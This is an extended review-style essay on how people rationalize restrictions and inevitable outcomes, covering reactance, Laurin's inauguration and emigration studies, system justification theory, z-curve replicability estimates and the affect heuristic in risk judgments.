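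The conflict could also arise because Kay and colleagues had no comparison group of students who rated a tuition increase without reading a forecast. Suppose such students would have rated its acceptability at 5 out of 10, while those who read that it was 20 percent likely rated it at 3, those who read 80 percent rated it at 4, and those who read that it was certain rated it at 6. Ratings would rise between the 20 and 80 percent forecasts, even though both forecasts made students dislike the increase more than if they had read no forecast.

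The phone study shows a slight hint of this pattern. Americans valued phoning most when the ban was somewhat likely, a little less when it was very likely, and least when it was certain. The difference between "somewhat likely" and "very likely" was far too small to distinguish from chance, but it was in the same direction as the tuition result. This explanation also fits the date experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which only near-certain odds changed students' views in advance.

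The results may also differ only by chance, as they often do with groups this small. Each group of drivers had between 25 and 32 people, and the groups in the tuition study were smaller still. A better experiment would have several hundred people per group and tell them that a loss of either money or a freedom was likely, certain or to be decided at random. It would also include people who heard no news, and ask everyone whether they thought they could still do something about the outcome.

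### How people stop resisting

Reactance may not last. In *Responses to uncontrollable outcomes* (1975), Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm combined reactance theory with research on learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated failure. They proposed that people who expect to control an outcome resist harder at first when they find that they can't. If they keep failing, they lose that expectation and give up. People who never expected control should give up without resisting.

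This model would explain why Laurin's two groups of drivers behaved so differently, because people still expect some control while a vote is pending and lose that expectation when a law is certain to pass. But people can give up without coming to like the outcome, as with the angler in the chemical plant town, who has stopped trying and still thinks the plant is terrible. Wortman and Brehm's model can therefore explain why the teacher might eventually stop organizing blockades, without implying that she will end up agreeing with the shopkeeper.

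Whether people resist may also depend on how closely they pay attention. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people generally reacted favorably to restrictive policies and played down the freedom they were losing. People resisted only when the researchers directed their full attention to the restriction. When the researchers also gave them something else to think about, people endorsed it. The teacher may have become angrier partly because she spends every evening thinking about the plant, while the shopkeeper thinks about it between customers.

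*Rationalization*, from Laurin's MAGIC Lab, suggests a related idea. Rationalizing involves self-deception, so people find it harder when they can catch themselves doing it. Someone thinking hard about a freedom she has lost can more easily notice that she has suddenly stopped caring about it.

The same person can resist a system at one time and accept it at another. In *From fighting the system to embracing it*, Knight, Tobin and Hornsey studied people who are especially prone to reactance and usually dislike authority. They found that losing a sense of control could make these people defend the system more, perhaps because believing in an orderly system restored some of that feeling.

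### Outcomes that people cannot undo

Permanence also helps make a restriction absolute. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, quote Adam Smith on "the never failing certainty with which all men, sooner or later, accommodate themselves" to a permanent situation. They argue that people first try to change an outcome they dislike, and adjust their view of it only when that fails. For example, people on a bad first date look for someone else, but people in a dull marriage may decide that their spouse is very kind.

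To test this, they ran a photography course for Harvard undergraduates. Each student took 12 photographs of life at the university, printed two of them, and gave one print away. Some students learned that they could swap the prints over the next few days. Others learned that the print they gave up would go to England immediately.

A few days later, students who couldn't swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than students who could (F(1, 22) = 5.68, p = .03). The researchers excluded the only student who asked to swap. About a week after the deadline, the gap remained, though the evidence was weaker (p = .06). Having the option to swap apparently made students enjoy their prints less, even though they never used it.

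However, the students knew before they chose whether they could change their minds, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ran another experiment in which people ranked nine art posters and took home either their third or their fourth choice. The experimenter didn't mention until afterward whether they could exchange it within a month. People who couldn't exchange the poster moved it up by about 0.7 places when they ranked all nine again, while those who could exchange it barely changed its position.

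Only 29 people took part in this comparison, and the difference was just significant (p = .05), so the study needs repeating with more people. More surprisingly, people asked to predict how they would feel didn't expect the right to exchange to make any difference. Most people in another group, given descriptions of both versions, said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges. People may therefore fight to keep the option of changing an outcome even when they would be happier without it.

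The students had chosen their prints and posters and liked them from the start, so these experiments can't show that people come to like something imposed on them. *Bounded Rationalization* (Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz, 2025) tested this in seven experiments with 2,557 participants. It argues that rationalization depends on acceptance, meaning how far an outcome feels resolved and settled. A person can accept an outcome in this sense and still dislike it.

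Costa describes several of the experiments in *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get*. In one, people rated features of hotels and, two weeks later, read that their employer had booked one of the hotels for them. They came to prefer that hotel, mainly by caring less about its drawbacks. In others, a computer or a coin flip assigned people to a boring transcription task or decided which charity would receive a donation, and people rationalized the result in the same way.

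Munz and colleagues think that three things help people accept an outcome: having chosen it, believing it is final, and agreeing with how it was decided. In one experiment, the researchers offered people a choice of free gifts and then took the choice away. They didn't rationalize the outcome at all, which is what reactance theory would predict. Similarly, a resident who believes that the regional authority took a bribe might never accept the chemical plant, even after trucks begin arriving every morning.

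The idea is useful because it covers both certainty and fairness in one explanation. But acceptance is hard to measure separately from its supposed effect. Someone who says she considers the matter settled may already have stopped minding, in which case acceptance would be another name for the change it is meant to explain. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only how final an outcome is and then measuring how much people like it.

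Munz and colleagues also used fairly large samples, which helps because older research on dissonance has replication problems. One standard method tests whether arguing against their own opinions changes people's minds when they feel they had a choice about arguing. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, defend a replication that found no such effect. They also found that small samples are a common problem across dissonance research, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the photograph and poster studies.

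### The day a law takes effect

*Inaugurating Rationalization*, Kristin Laurin's 2018 article, reports that people rationalized expected changes more once they took effect. This may be because even a certain outcome can feel more real once it happens. The theory about absolute restrictions doesn't by itself explain this increase.

The simplest of her three studies concerned San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, she recruited residents through Facebook ads and surveyed them on the Tuesday before or after the ban took effect. Those surveyed afterward thought the ban was less of an inconvenience and less of an infringement on people's rights.

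Different people answered before and after the ban, so the second group might have liked it all along. Residents also had a few days to find out how little it affected them. Someone who had worried about going thirsty could have bought a can of water and changed her mind for a good reason.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the study of Ontario's smoking ban followed 248 smokers over time. They first estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, including the parks and restaurant patios where the province was about to forbid it. Some answered again just before the ban and gave much the same figures. Others answered again just after it and said they had smoked less in the forbidden places than they had originally reported.

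Laurin's explanation is that the smokers had adjusted their memories so that the ban would seem like a smaller loss. This kind of rationalization didn't require them to say anything good about the law. But smoking on a patio had just become an offense, and some of them may have remembered correctly and preferred not to admit how often they did it.

The inauguration study is the strongest of the three. Laurin registered its design and analysis in advance and surveyed a nationally representative sample of 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, in the week before the January 2017 inauguration, and within three days after it. The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants were nearly twice as likely to express more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. This indicates how common the shift was, but not how large it was.

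Even people who had preferred another candidate or thought Trump performed badly at the inauguration became somewhat more favorable toward him. The pattern was the same whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. This makes it harder to argue that they were just responding to a good speech, although people are not always aware of what has influenced them.

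Trump's presidency also felt more real to participants after the inauguration, and this feeling seemed to account for their change in attitude. Laurin suggests that when something becomes part of the present, people feel less able to change it and more able to change how they feel about it. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that attitudes changed. She didn't control how real the presidency felt, so it may have felt more real because people had warmed to Trump. She also had no comparison group, since every American lived through the same inauguration.

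Laurin's studies don't seem to have a published direct replication. A road charge would be a good opportunity for one. Before New York's congestion pricing began in January 2025, the Association for Psychological Science used her findings to predict that drivers would view the charge more favorably once it took effect. But a rise in support would be ambiguous, because a driver who gets to work ten minutes sooner has a practical reason to like the charge more. A proper test would have to survey the same drivers the day before the charge began and again after it began, before they could notice any change in traffic.

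If Laurin is right, polls taken before a change will usually overestimate how much opposition remains afterward, though this can't hold in every case. *How Do I Carry All This Now?* (2021) examines why consumers resisted Chile's nationwide ban on plastic bags in 2019. When a ban makes shoppers rethink how they get their groceries home, every trip reminds them of what they have lost, which may keep their attention on the restriction.

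### What a court ruling changes

Court rulings let researchers study what happens when a decision becomes official. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) began with an experiment before the Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling. More than 1,600 people took part, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read a fictional expert opinion that the Court would very likely legalize gay marriage nationwide, and others read that it very likely would not.

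People who read that legalization was likely became more supportive of gay marriage and thought that other Americans supported it more too. This may be anticipatory rationalization, but readers could also have inferred that the Court had good reasons, or that the country was changing and they should keep up with it. The experiment had a much larger sample than the tuition study, but it can't separate these explanations.

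Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people five times around the real decision. After the ruling, people saw other Americans as more supportive of gay marriage, but their own opinions didn't reliably change. They found the same pattern in separate data in which different people answered each time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggests that people's other views, such as their religious beliefs, keep their personal opinions from changing.

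These results differ from Laurin's, and the timing may explain part of the difference. If many people already expected the ruling, those inclined to rationalize it may have done so before the first survey. The ruling also changed little in most respondents' daily lives, so they had less reason to adjust than a smoker in Ontario. Anyone who hears less opposition after a decision should check whether people have changed their minds or are keeping quiet because they now think they are in the minority.

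How a decision is made may also matter. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research that found anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that passed their own legislation. This fits the idea that people accept outcomes more readily when they accept the process behind them. However, those states may have legalized gay marriage because attitudes there were already changing quickly.

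The Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion is a harder test, because it took away a freedom and most Americans opposed it. A draft leaked on May 2 made the outcome look likely, and the Court issued the ruling in June. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed people before the leak, after the leak and after the ruling. They conducted 5,489 interviews with a panel surveyed repeatedly and 10,107 with separate samples.

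Clark and colleagues first asked people for their own opinions about abortion after the leak, so these answers show what changed between a likely ruling and an official one. In the panel, support for legal abortion didn't detectably change. In the separate samples it rose by 2.6 percentage points, though we would expect rationalization to lower it. People's estimates of other Americans' support for legal abortion also rose, by 2.4 points in the panel and 2.0 in the separate samples. Clark and colleagues think this happened because the media covered opposition to the ruling so much.

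The leak did make people more willing to say that the Court should overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 case that had established the right. In the panel, support for overturning it rose 3.0 points overall and 5.7 points among Republicans, who drove the increase. Republicans may have been rationalizing an outcome they wanted that now seemed likely, but they may also have been following judges they trusted. Democrats' ratings of the Court's legitimacy fell 11.3 points between the first and last surveys, and their support for adding judges and setting term limits grew.

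Laurin and colleagues could reply that the ruling was never absolute. States could still protect abortion, and a future Court could reverse the decision, so people had reason to keep fighting. This may be true, but almost any law leaves some room for repeal, exemption or weak enforcement. If researchers decide how absolute a restriction was only after seeing whether people resisted it, the theory can explain every result. They would need to ask people beforehand how final they think a decision is, then see whether those who think it is final come to accept it and the others don't.

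## Defending the system one depends on

The clerk in the chemical plant town defended the regional authority rather than the plant. If the authority had rejected the plant, he would probably have defended that decision too. People with this kind of loyalty can keep defending an authority through a long run of bad decisions.

John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory in 1994 to explain this kind of loyalty. They started from the observation that members of low-status groups often accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves, which is hard to explain if people believe stereotypes because they flatter them or their group. A poor man's belief that the poor are lazy flatters neither him nor other poor people, but Jost and Banaji suggested that it lets him see the world as fair, with people getting what they deserve.

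Suppose a cleaner at a bank learns that its executives earn two hundred times her wage. She could defend herself by thinking that she works harder than the other cleaners. She could defend her group by thinking that the bank would have to close within a week without cleaners. Or she could defend the system by deciding that the executives must have earned their money, although this would suggest that she deserves her low pay too. An executive who thinks the pay is fair might have all three motives at once, so researchers can learn more about the third motive by studying the cleaner.

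In a later retrospective, Jost traces the theory to several older ideas, including Melvin Lerner's research on the belief in a just world, studies of low-status people who prefer a higher-status group to their own, and Elster's work on ideological illusions.

Anticipatory rationalization concerns one outcome at a time. A student who accepts a tuition increase won't necessarily think better of the university's parking rules. According to system justification theory, however, people defend a whole system and judge its parts accordingly. If so, news that ties people more closely to their country should also change their opinion of practices the news didn't cover.

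The theory also describes people who go beyond giving up and defend the system. In PsyPost's *Why do people defend unjust, inept and corrupt systems*, the psychologist Aaron Kay says when people justify the status quo, "they also come to see it as what should be." The angler in the plant town has stopped fighting the authority, but he hasn't come to think it should be in charge.

### What people might get out of it

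*A systematic review of motivated system justification among youth* (2024) lists the needs this motive supposedly serves. Believing that society is fair reduces uncertainty, makes the world feel safer and gives people a view they can share with others. It should also make them feel better, which researchers call its palliative function.

Valdes (2025), in *Across borders and time*, tested the palliative claim with four waves of surveys in New Zealand. In a standard analysis, people who thought the system was fairer later reported greater life satisfaction, which in turn predicted that they would report a higher position in society. But some people may be consistently more contented than others, and so rate both their lives and the system more highly. The effect disappeared when Valdes used a stricter method that separates these lasting differences between people from changes within each person.

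Laurin and Jettinghoff (2020), in *What kind of rationalization is system justification?*, suggest another explanation. People who see an injustice and do nothing about it need to justify their inaction, and the easiest way is to decide that nothing was wrong. Even the shopkeeper, who didn't choose the plant, would then have a decision of his own to justify, because he chose to stay at home while other people were protesting.

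### Four conditions that should strengthen the motive

Strikes and revolutions show that people don't always defend the system. Kay and Friesen (2011), in *On Social Stability and Social Change*, name four situations in which people should be more likely to defend it: when someone threatens it, when they depend on it, when they can't leave it, and when they feel little control over their own lives.

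In a typical threat experiment, participants read a short article claiming that their country is in decline. Wakslak, Jost and Bauer (2011) cite studies in Israel and the United States in which such threats made people more likely to endorse complementary stereotypes such as "poor but honest", which give each group some virtues and some faults. Calling the poor honest makes poverty look less cruel. People can also justify poverty by calling the poor lazy, which makes it look deserved. Kay, Jost and Young examined both kinds of justification in *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* (2005), one of the American studies.

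In a nationally representative sample of American employees, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) found that people who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. People who felt powerless in general also saw the economic system as more legitimate. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since someone who trusts her supervisor may settle in, take on a mortgage and come to depend on the job. But van der Toorn and colleagues also ran experiments that made people feel powerless, and concluded from them that dependence leads people to see authorities as legitimate.

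People who feel they have little control over their lives should be more likely to defend the system, because an orderly system can make up for the control they lack. Someone who has lost his job and his health may find it comforting that competent people run the country. This fits the finding by Knight and colleagues that a loss of control could lead even people who dislike authority to defend the system.

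Depending on a system is easy to confuse with being unable to leave it. An AI engineer with offers from three rival companies depends heavily on the AI industry but could easily leave her employer. Under the theory, she should therefore be more motivated to defend the industry than the company.

The conditions can also conflict. A report that the government may soon fall threatens the system, which should make people defend it more, but it also makes the system look less permanent, which should make them defend it less. Researchers would have to say beforehand which effect they expect to be stronger.

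Laurin (2008), in *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, tested the effect of permanence with 43 Canadians. They read either that the share of women among top executives would stay about the same until 2010 or that it would change sharply, and then said how willing they were to support soup kitchens, job training and other programs for disadvantaged people. Laurin treated low support as a sign of system justification, since backing such programs means admitting that something needs fixing.

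She reports that news of change in either direction increased support. But in the averages printed in the thesis, support was higher among people who expected no change (5.45 out of 7) than among those who expected change (4.86). She may have swapped the labels. Until someone checks the data, the experiment can't be used as evidence for either side.

### Telling people that they can't leave

Laurin's other experiments were about whether people can leave a system. Being unable to leave differs slightly from perceived inevitability, because a person can be unable to leave a country that is changing fast. She argues that both make people expect the system to keep affecting them, which makes its unfairness more threatening.

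In *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*, Laurin, Shepherd and Kay (2010) report three experiments on whether people defend a system more when they can't easily leave it. One of the experiments was about a university instead of a country. In another, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, 28 Canadian women read that moving out of Canada would become either easier or harder over the next few years. They then read that men's starting salaries were 20 percent higher than women's. Those told that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the pay gap on a problem with the country.

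Laurin's thesis gives more detail about what appears to be the same experiment. She recruited 28 women and 26 men on campus and gave each a chocolate bar. The participants rated from 1 to 9 how much the gap was due to "genuine differences between men and women" and how much to "unfairness in Canadian society".

Women who read that Canada was hard to leave rated genuine differences at an average of 5.23 as an explanation for the gap, compared with 3.07 among women who read that it was easy to leave (p < .006). They rated unfairness lower, at 5.15 compared with 6.43, but this difference was not statistically significant (p < .10). Men's explanations hardly changed, even though they also believed what they had read about emigration. Laurin thinks this is because the gap did not threaten them.

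The result is interesting because someone who is stuck in a country has more reason to fix it than someone who can leave. But *No Exit*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, exaggerates it by suggesting that restrictions may turn citizens into "passionate defenders of the status quo". The women who thought they were stuck rated the two explanations almost equally, so they were closer to undecided than to passionate.

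There were also only about 14 women in each group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.78 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.4 standard deviations, the experiment would detect it about one time in six, and the measured difference would then be at least about 0.78, nearly twice the true size. The difference Laurin found was about one standard deviation.

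Laurin also tried to show that women justified the gap because they thought it would be hard to leave. The test for this is whether perceived difficulty still predicts justification after controlling for which article each woman read. The thesis gives a coefficient of 0.45 for this and calls it significant, but that number seems to be the simple correlation, before any control. The article correlated 0.73 with perceived difficulty and 0.46 with justification, so the controlled coefficient should be

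(0.45 − 0.73 × 0.46) / (1 − 0.73²) ≈ 0.24

With 28 women, chance could easily produce a coefficient of 0.24. The article may have affected the women's explanations, but this analysis doesn't show that it did so by making them feel stuck.

### Did the women only draw an inference?

People might simply infer that a country that is hard to leave is also fairer. To test this, Laurin gave 62 Canadian women an article saying that either Canada or Germany was becoming hard to leave, then asked them to explain a pay gap in one of the two countries. The article about Germany should make the German pay gap look fairer if the women were only drawing an inference, but not if they were protecting themselves, because they didn't live in Germany.

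The table shows how much higher they rated unfairness than genuine differences. Smaller numbers mean more justification.

| | Read that Canada is hard to leave | Read that Germany is hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a Canadian pay gap | 0.15 | 2.39 |
| Explaining a German pay gap | 3.56 | 1.94 |

The article about Canada reduced the number for the Canadian gap by a statistically significant 2.24 points, while the article about Germany reduced the number for the German gap by 1.62 points, which wasn't significant. Laurin concluded that inference couldn't explain her results. But the two reductions differ by only 0.62 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 implied by the published tests. The experiment therefore provides no real evidence that the women treated their own country differently, and the pattern is close to what inference would predict.

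One figure in this analysis is also wrong. Laurin reports an F of 30.36 for the overall pattern, with a p value of .01, but the follow-up tests imply an F of about 6.7, which does match that p value. The 2010 article claims that its second study showed a motivated process. That claim is too strong if it relied on this experiment.

In another experiment, Laurin asked 35 Canadians how much they supported programs for disadvantaged people. Those who read that Canada was becoming hard to leave averaged 5.35 out of 7, compared with 6.00 for those who read that it was becoming easy to leave (p < .01). This supports her prediction, but the groups were again very small and she made no comparison with another country.

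### From "is" to "ought"

Asking people how things should be tests the theory more directly. In *Women and (dis)interest in government*, Friesen (2009) describes injunctification, in which people motivated to justify their system come to see the current state of affairs as the most desirable. Friesen's two studies suggest that injunctification can help keep women out of politics. If most politicians are men, people may conclude that politics is a job for men, and women may then be less inclined to run.

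In the four studies in *Inequality, discrimination, and the power of the status quo*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2009) strengthened people's motive to justify the system, for example by threatening it. They then asked about existing arrangements in political power and public funding, and about the numbers of women in politics and business. According to Day and Fiske (2017), people came to see it as right that many politicians were rich. Kay and colleagues also found that people thought less of those who went against the status quo.

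An example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose some people read that women hold 20 percent of the seats in a parliament, others read that they hold 35 percent, and all are asked what the share should be. If their average answers are 40 and 42 percent respectively, reading the higher figure raised the answer by 2 points. That could happen because people tend to give answers near a number they have just seen. Now suppose that among people who first read a passage attacking their country, the averages are 30 and 42 percent. The difference is now 12 points, and that tendency can't explain the extra 10, because people saw the same two figures whether or not they had read the attack.

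Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018), in *System justification*, regard injunctification as direct evidence for the motive to justify the system and complementary stereotypes as indirect evidence. This seems right, because someone might say that the poor are honest just from having met some honest poor people. Without the motive, it is harder to explain why someone's ideals would follow whatever he believes the current arrangement to be, and follow it more closely after an attack on his country.

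Something similar may happen in private life. Laurin, Kille and Eibach (2013) found that people who thought their relationship status was unlikely to change held it up more strongly as an ideal for others. A man who expects to stay single may start recommending single life to his friends. No social system is at stake here, so perhaps people defend systems without having a special motive to do so.

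### Explanations without a system motive

People may also assume that whatever exists is good. Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall (2009), in *The Existence Bias*, argue that this is a mental shortcut. Shops that last are usually good in some way, and a path that many people have taken probably leads somewhere. Someone who applies the same rule to a pay scale will approve of it even if they have no need for reassurance.

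Eidelman and colleagues found that people rated an existing state of affairs more favorably than an alternative. In one study, imagining an event made people think it was more likely, and they then rated it more favorably. The election and tuition studies looked for the same effect, but here people had no threat or loss to reconcile themselves to. The bias even extended to how attractive a shape looked and how good something tasted, where people had no social order to defend.

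The shortcut can explain why people favor what exists, but it can't easily explain why they would favor it more when they are threatened or stuck. The case for a separate motive therefore rests on experiments that test whether being threatened or stuck has this effect, and their statistical evidence is the weakest.

Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears offer another alternative, the social identity model of system attitudes. They argue that people usually support a system because it serves a group they belong to, which can be as large as their country. A woman who learns that she will remain Canadian may defend Canada because being Canadian is part of who she is. People in low-status groups may also support a system because they hope it will eventually let their group rise. For example, a woman at a company with few female managers might defend its promotion rules because she expects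 them to benefit women within ten years.

Laurin gives several reasons why group identity can't explain her results. Participants identified with Canada about as much after reading that it was hard to leave (5.11) as after reading that it was easy (4.97). If people were defending Canada as their group, men should have defended it too. And people who are stuck in a group usually try harder to improve it, but her participants became less willing to support programs for disadvantaged Canadians.

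The point about the programs is the strongest, because group loyalty would more likely have increased support. The point about identity comes from a pilot test with fewer than 50 people, which could easily have missed a moderate increase. The point about men depends on a difference between the sexes in one small experiment.

Defenders of the theory can also accept that group interest matters. The 2024 review of research on youth lists self-interest as one reason privileged people support the status quo. The remaining dispute is whether disadvantaged people support it for reasons unrelated to their interests.

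Valdes tested this on a larger scale and found that, in both China and the United States, people who placed themselves higher in society thought the system was fairer. Data from 42 countries also mostly favored explanations based on self-interest and group interest. Supporters of the theory have sometimes predicted instead that people at the bottom of society will defend it more than people at the top, because they have more unfairness to explain away. Laurin raised this possibility, which she called "a depressing thought", in the article about her experiment.

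The results from New Zealand's 2023 election were more mixed. People's views of the system generally followed their interests, depending on whether their side had won or lost. But among disadvantaged people on the losing side, a sense that the system was under threat explained continued support better than optimism about the future did. This is evidence for system justification in the group where the hope explanation should have done best. However, Valdes didn't control who felt threatened, so people who already valued the system may have been quicker to see threats to it.

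### What a z-curve shows

Sotola and Credé (2022), in *On the predicted replicability of two decades of experimental research on system justification*, estimated how reliable the theory's experiments are as a group. They used a z-curve, a method for estimating the power of a set of studies from their p values.

The method works because studies of real effects with high statistical power usually produce very small p values. If many significant results fall just below .05, the studies probably had low power, and researchers may have left their failures unpublished. In Sotola (2023), *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?*, two hypothetical groups of researchers look for the same effect of 0.3 standard deviations, one with 580 participants per study and the other with 175. The table is based on his figures, with two more cases worked out in the same way.

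| Power of the studies | Share of significant results with p between .01 and .05 |
|---|---|
| 95 percent (580 participants) | About 11 percent |
| 50 percent (175 participants) | About 46 percent |
| 16 percent | About 67 percent |
| No real effect | 80 percent |

In a z-curve analysis, researchers convert each p value into a z score, which measures how far a result is from zero. A p value of .05 becomes 1.96, and a p value of .001 becomes about 3.3. The researchers keep only the significant results, since journals are much more likely to publish those. They then find the mixture of strong and weak studies that best reproduces the pattern of scores above 1.96, and use it to estimate how many results fell below 1.96 and were never published.

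Sotola and Credé applied this method to 116 papers with 232 samples and estimated an average power of 16 percent. If researchers repeated these studies with the same methods and sample sizes, only about one in six would find a significant effect. Laurin's experiment with 28 women would have about the same power if the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations.

The method has a fairly good record. Sotola collected 163 findings that large projects had tried to replicate, of which 52 percent held up. The midpoint of the two estimates from a z-curve of the original studies was 51 percent. But he found signs that the method was less accurate for some kinds of studies than for others, and an average can't show which findings are real. A literature with an average power of 16 percent could contain a few sound experiments among many very weak ones. Low power also doesn't show that an effect is absent,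 because a study too small to detect a real effect reliably is usually too small to rule one out.

### Recent replications

Replications are better evidence about particular findings. In *A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan*, Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues (2026) reported two preregistered experiments based on the 2005 study by Kay, Jost and Young. Neither showed the predicted effects.

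Kakimoto and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For example, a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of no effect means the results were ten times as likely if the threat had no effect as if it had one. This is more informative than a large p value, which might only mean the study was too small.

The motive to defend the system supposedly meets basic needs for certainty and safety, so it ought to exist in Japan too. A defender of the theory could reply that Japan's political context differs from that of Western countries, which is why *The role of system justification theory in support of the government* (2023) examined whether the theory applies there. An article that alarms Americans might not alarm Japanese readers. But if researchers have to rewrite the threat for each country, they should show that people found it threatening before they test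 its other effects.

*Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor* reports another failure. In two online experiments, a threat to the system didn't affect whether people saw the poor as lazy or honest. One experiment used an implicit measure, which makes it less likely that people were just hiding their real opinions. The article appeared in a journal dedicated to null results, which has the opposite bias from most journals, so it deserves some caution too.

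In *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, Jylhä, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a practical use of the theory. Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith had reported in 2010 that people who strongly defend the status quo would support environmental protection if it was presented as a way to preserve their country's way of life. Jylhä and colleagues preregistered a repeat of the experiment with 567 people. They made participants feel dependent on their country, then gave them either the way-of-life message or a neutral one.

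The message changed how people's support for the system related to their likelihood of signing petitions, but it didn't detectably change how that support related to their environmental intentions. A researcher who had measured only one of these outcomes could have concluded that the message clearly worked or clearly failed, depending on which one.

The replication also included people who read no message. Among them, those who defended the system more had weaker environmental intentions. Both messages in the original study may therefore have weakened this link. If so, comparing them with each other would have hidden the effect. Jylhä and colleagues also warn that reminding people how much they depend on their country could discourage opponents of the status quo who would otherwise have supported environmental action.

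### Which parts of the theory hold up

Many people call an arrangement fair even though they do badly under it. That finding is still sound because it comes from surveys rather than small experiments, but it doesn't establish their motive. According to the youth review, one in four American women oppose affirmative action, yet a woman can oppose it because she thinks it works badly. Valdes's surveys also suggest that people who feel they are doing well are usually the system's more reliable supporters.

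Dependence has the best support of the four conditions, because its link with legitimacy appears in a nationally representative sample as well as in experiments, although the direction of cause is less certain than the link. Threat has the weakest support. Researchers have used it for two decades, but the recent attempts to replicate its effect on stereotypes have failed. These failures don't directly refute the 2009 studies of injunctification, which measured something else. But several of those studies also depended on strengthening the motive to defend the system, and they need large replications of their own.

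The claim that people defend a system because they can't leave it is plausible. It fits the evidence that people grow fonder of photographs they can't exchange and of hotels someone else has booked for them. But the experiments on emigration were too small to confirm it, and the comparison between Canada and Germany didn't rule out inference as an explanation.

The American diversity visa lottery would allow a much better test. Every year, the United States randomly selects people from millions of applicants around the world for the chance to immigrate. Researchers could ask applicants how fair they think their own country is, before the draw and again a few days after it. Losing gives applicants no new evidence about the quality of their country. If those who lost began to rate its courts, schools and wages as fairer while those who won did not, inference from evidence would be a poor explanation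 for the change. Researchers would still need to check whether the winners' ratings had fallen, since people about to leave may have their own reasons to think badly of home.

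## Does accepting an outcome make it seem less dangerous?

In the main experiments on inevitability, researchers asked people how much they liked an outcome, not how dangerous they thought it was. The shopkeeper in the chemical plant town could change his mind about one but not the other. Similarly, people in the hotel experiment by Munz and colleagues may have cared less about a hotel's drawbacks while still believing the drawbacks were there.

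Surveys can easily miss a change in perceived danger. Suppose the shopkeeper thought in May that the plant had a 50 percent chance of going ahead and, if it did, a 20 percent chance of a serious leak within ten years, which made the overall chance of a leak 10 percent. By July he is certain that the plant is coming, and he has persuaded himself that the chance of a serious leak is only 15 percent. His overall estimate has risen from 10 to 15 percent, so a pollster who asked how likely a leak was would conclude that he had become more worried. To detect the change, she would have to ask him how dangerous the plant would be if it went ahead.

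Accepting an outcome might make people feel good about it, and so judge it to be less dangerous. People might also deny a danger they can't escape, or avoid learning about it, without liking the outcome any better.

### Judging risks by how much one likes a technology

The more benefit people see in a technology, the less dangerous they tend to think it is. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern with two measures and linked it to people's overall opinion of each technology or activity. People who liked something tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low.

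The pattern is odd because useful things are often dangerous. Societies put up with cars because cars are useful, and they tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use their general feeling about a thing to judge both its risks and its benefits, instead of weighing each separately. This mental shortcut is called the affect heuristic.

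But people might also produce the pattern by thinking carefully. Someone who has to rate the risk of X-rays might subtract the benefits from the risk and report the result. That takes some effort, so time pressure should make people do it less and rely on a shortcut more.

To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Some students had about five seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings for an item averaged −.37 among the hurried students and −.12 among the rest. For chemical plants, it was −.62 and −.10. Hurried students who thought chemical plants were useful usually thought they were fairly safe too, while among the other students the two judgments were almost unrelated.

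The evidence was weaker when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items. The correlations averaged −.45 with time pressure and −.33 without it. This difference fell just short of significance in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p value of about .11.

If time pressure does strengthen the link, the affect heuristic may matter less for people who have had time to think. The shopkeeper had two months to consider the plant, and many AI builders have spent years thinking about their systems, though not necessarily about the dangers.

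### Reading about benefits and rating risks

Finucane and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to acceptance because it changed how beneficial people thought a technology was. The participants were 213 University of Oregon students, according to the article, although its four groups add up to 219. They rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and benefit on 10-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated all three again. One group read that the benefits were high, one that the benefits were low, one that the risks were high, and one that the risks were low.

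Each text discussed either risks or benefits, but not both. Even so, students who read that nuclear power was safe raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students were less predictable. The texts changed the judgment they addressed as intended only half the time. When they did, the other judgment moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 23 percent and stayed the same in 31 percent.

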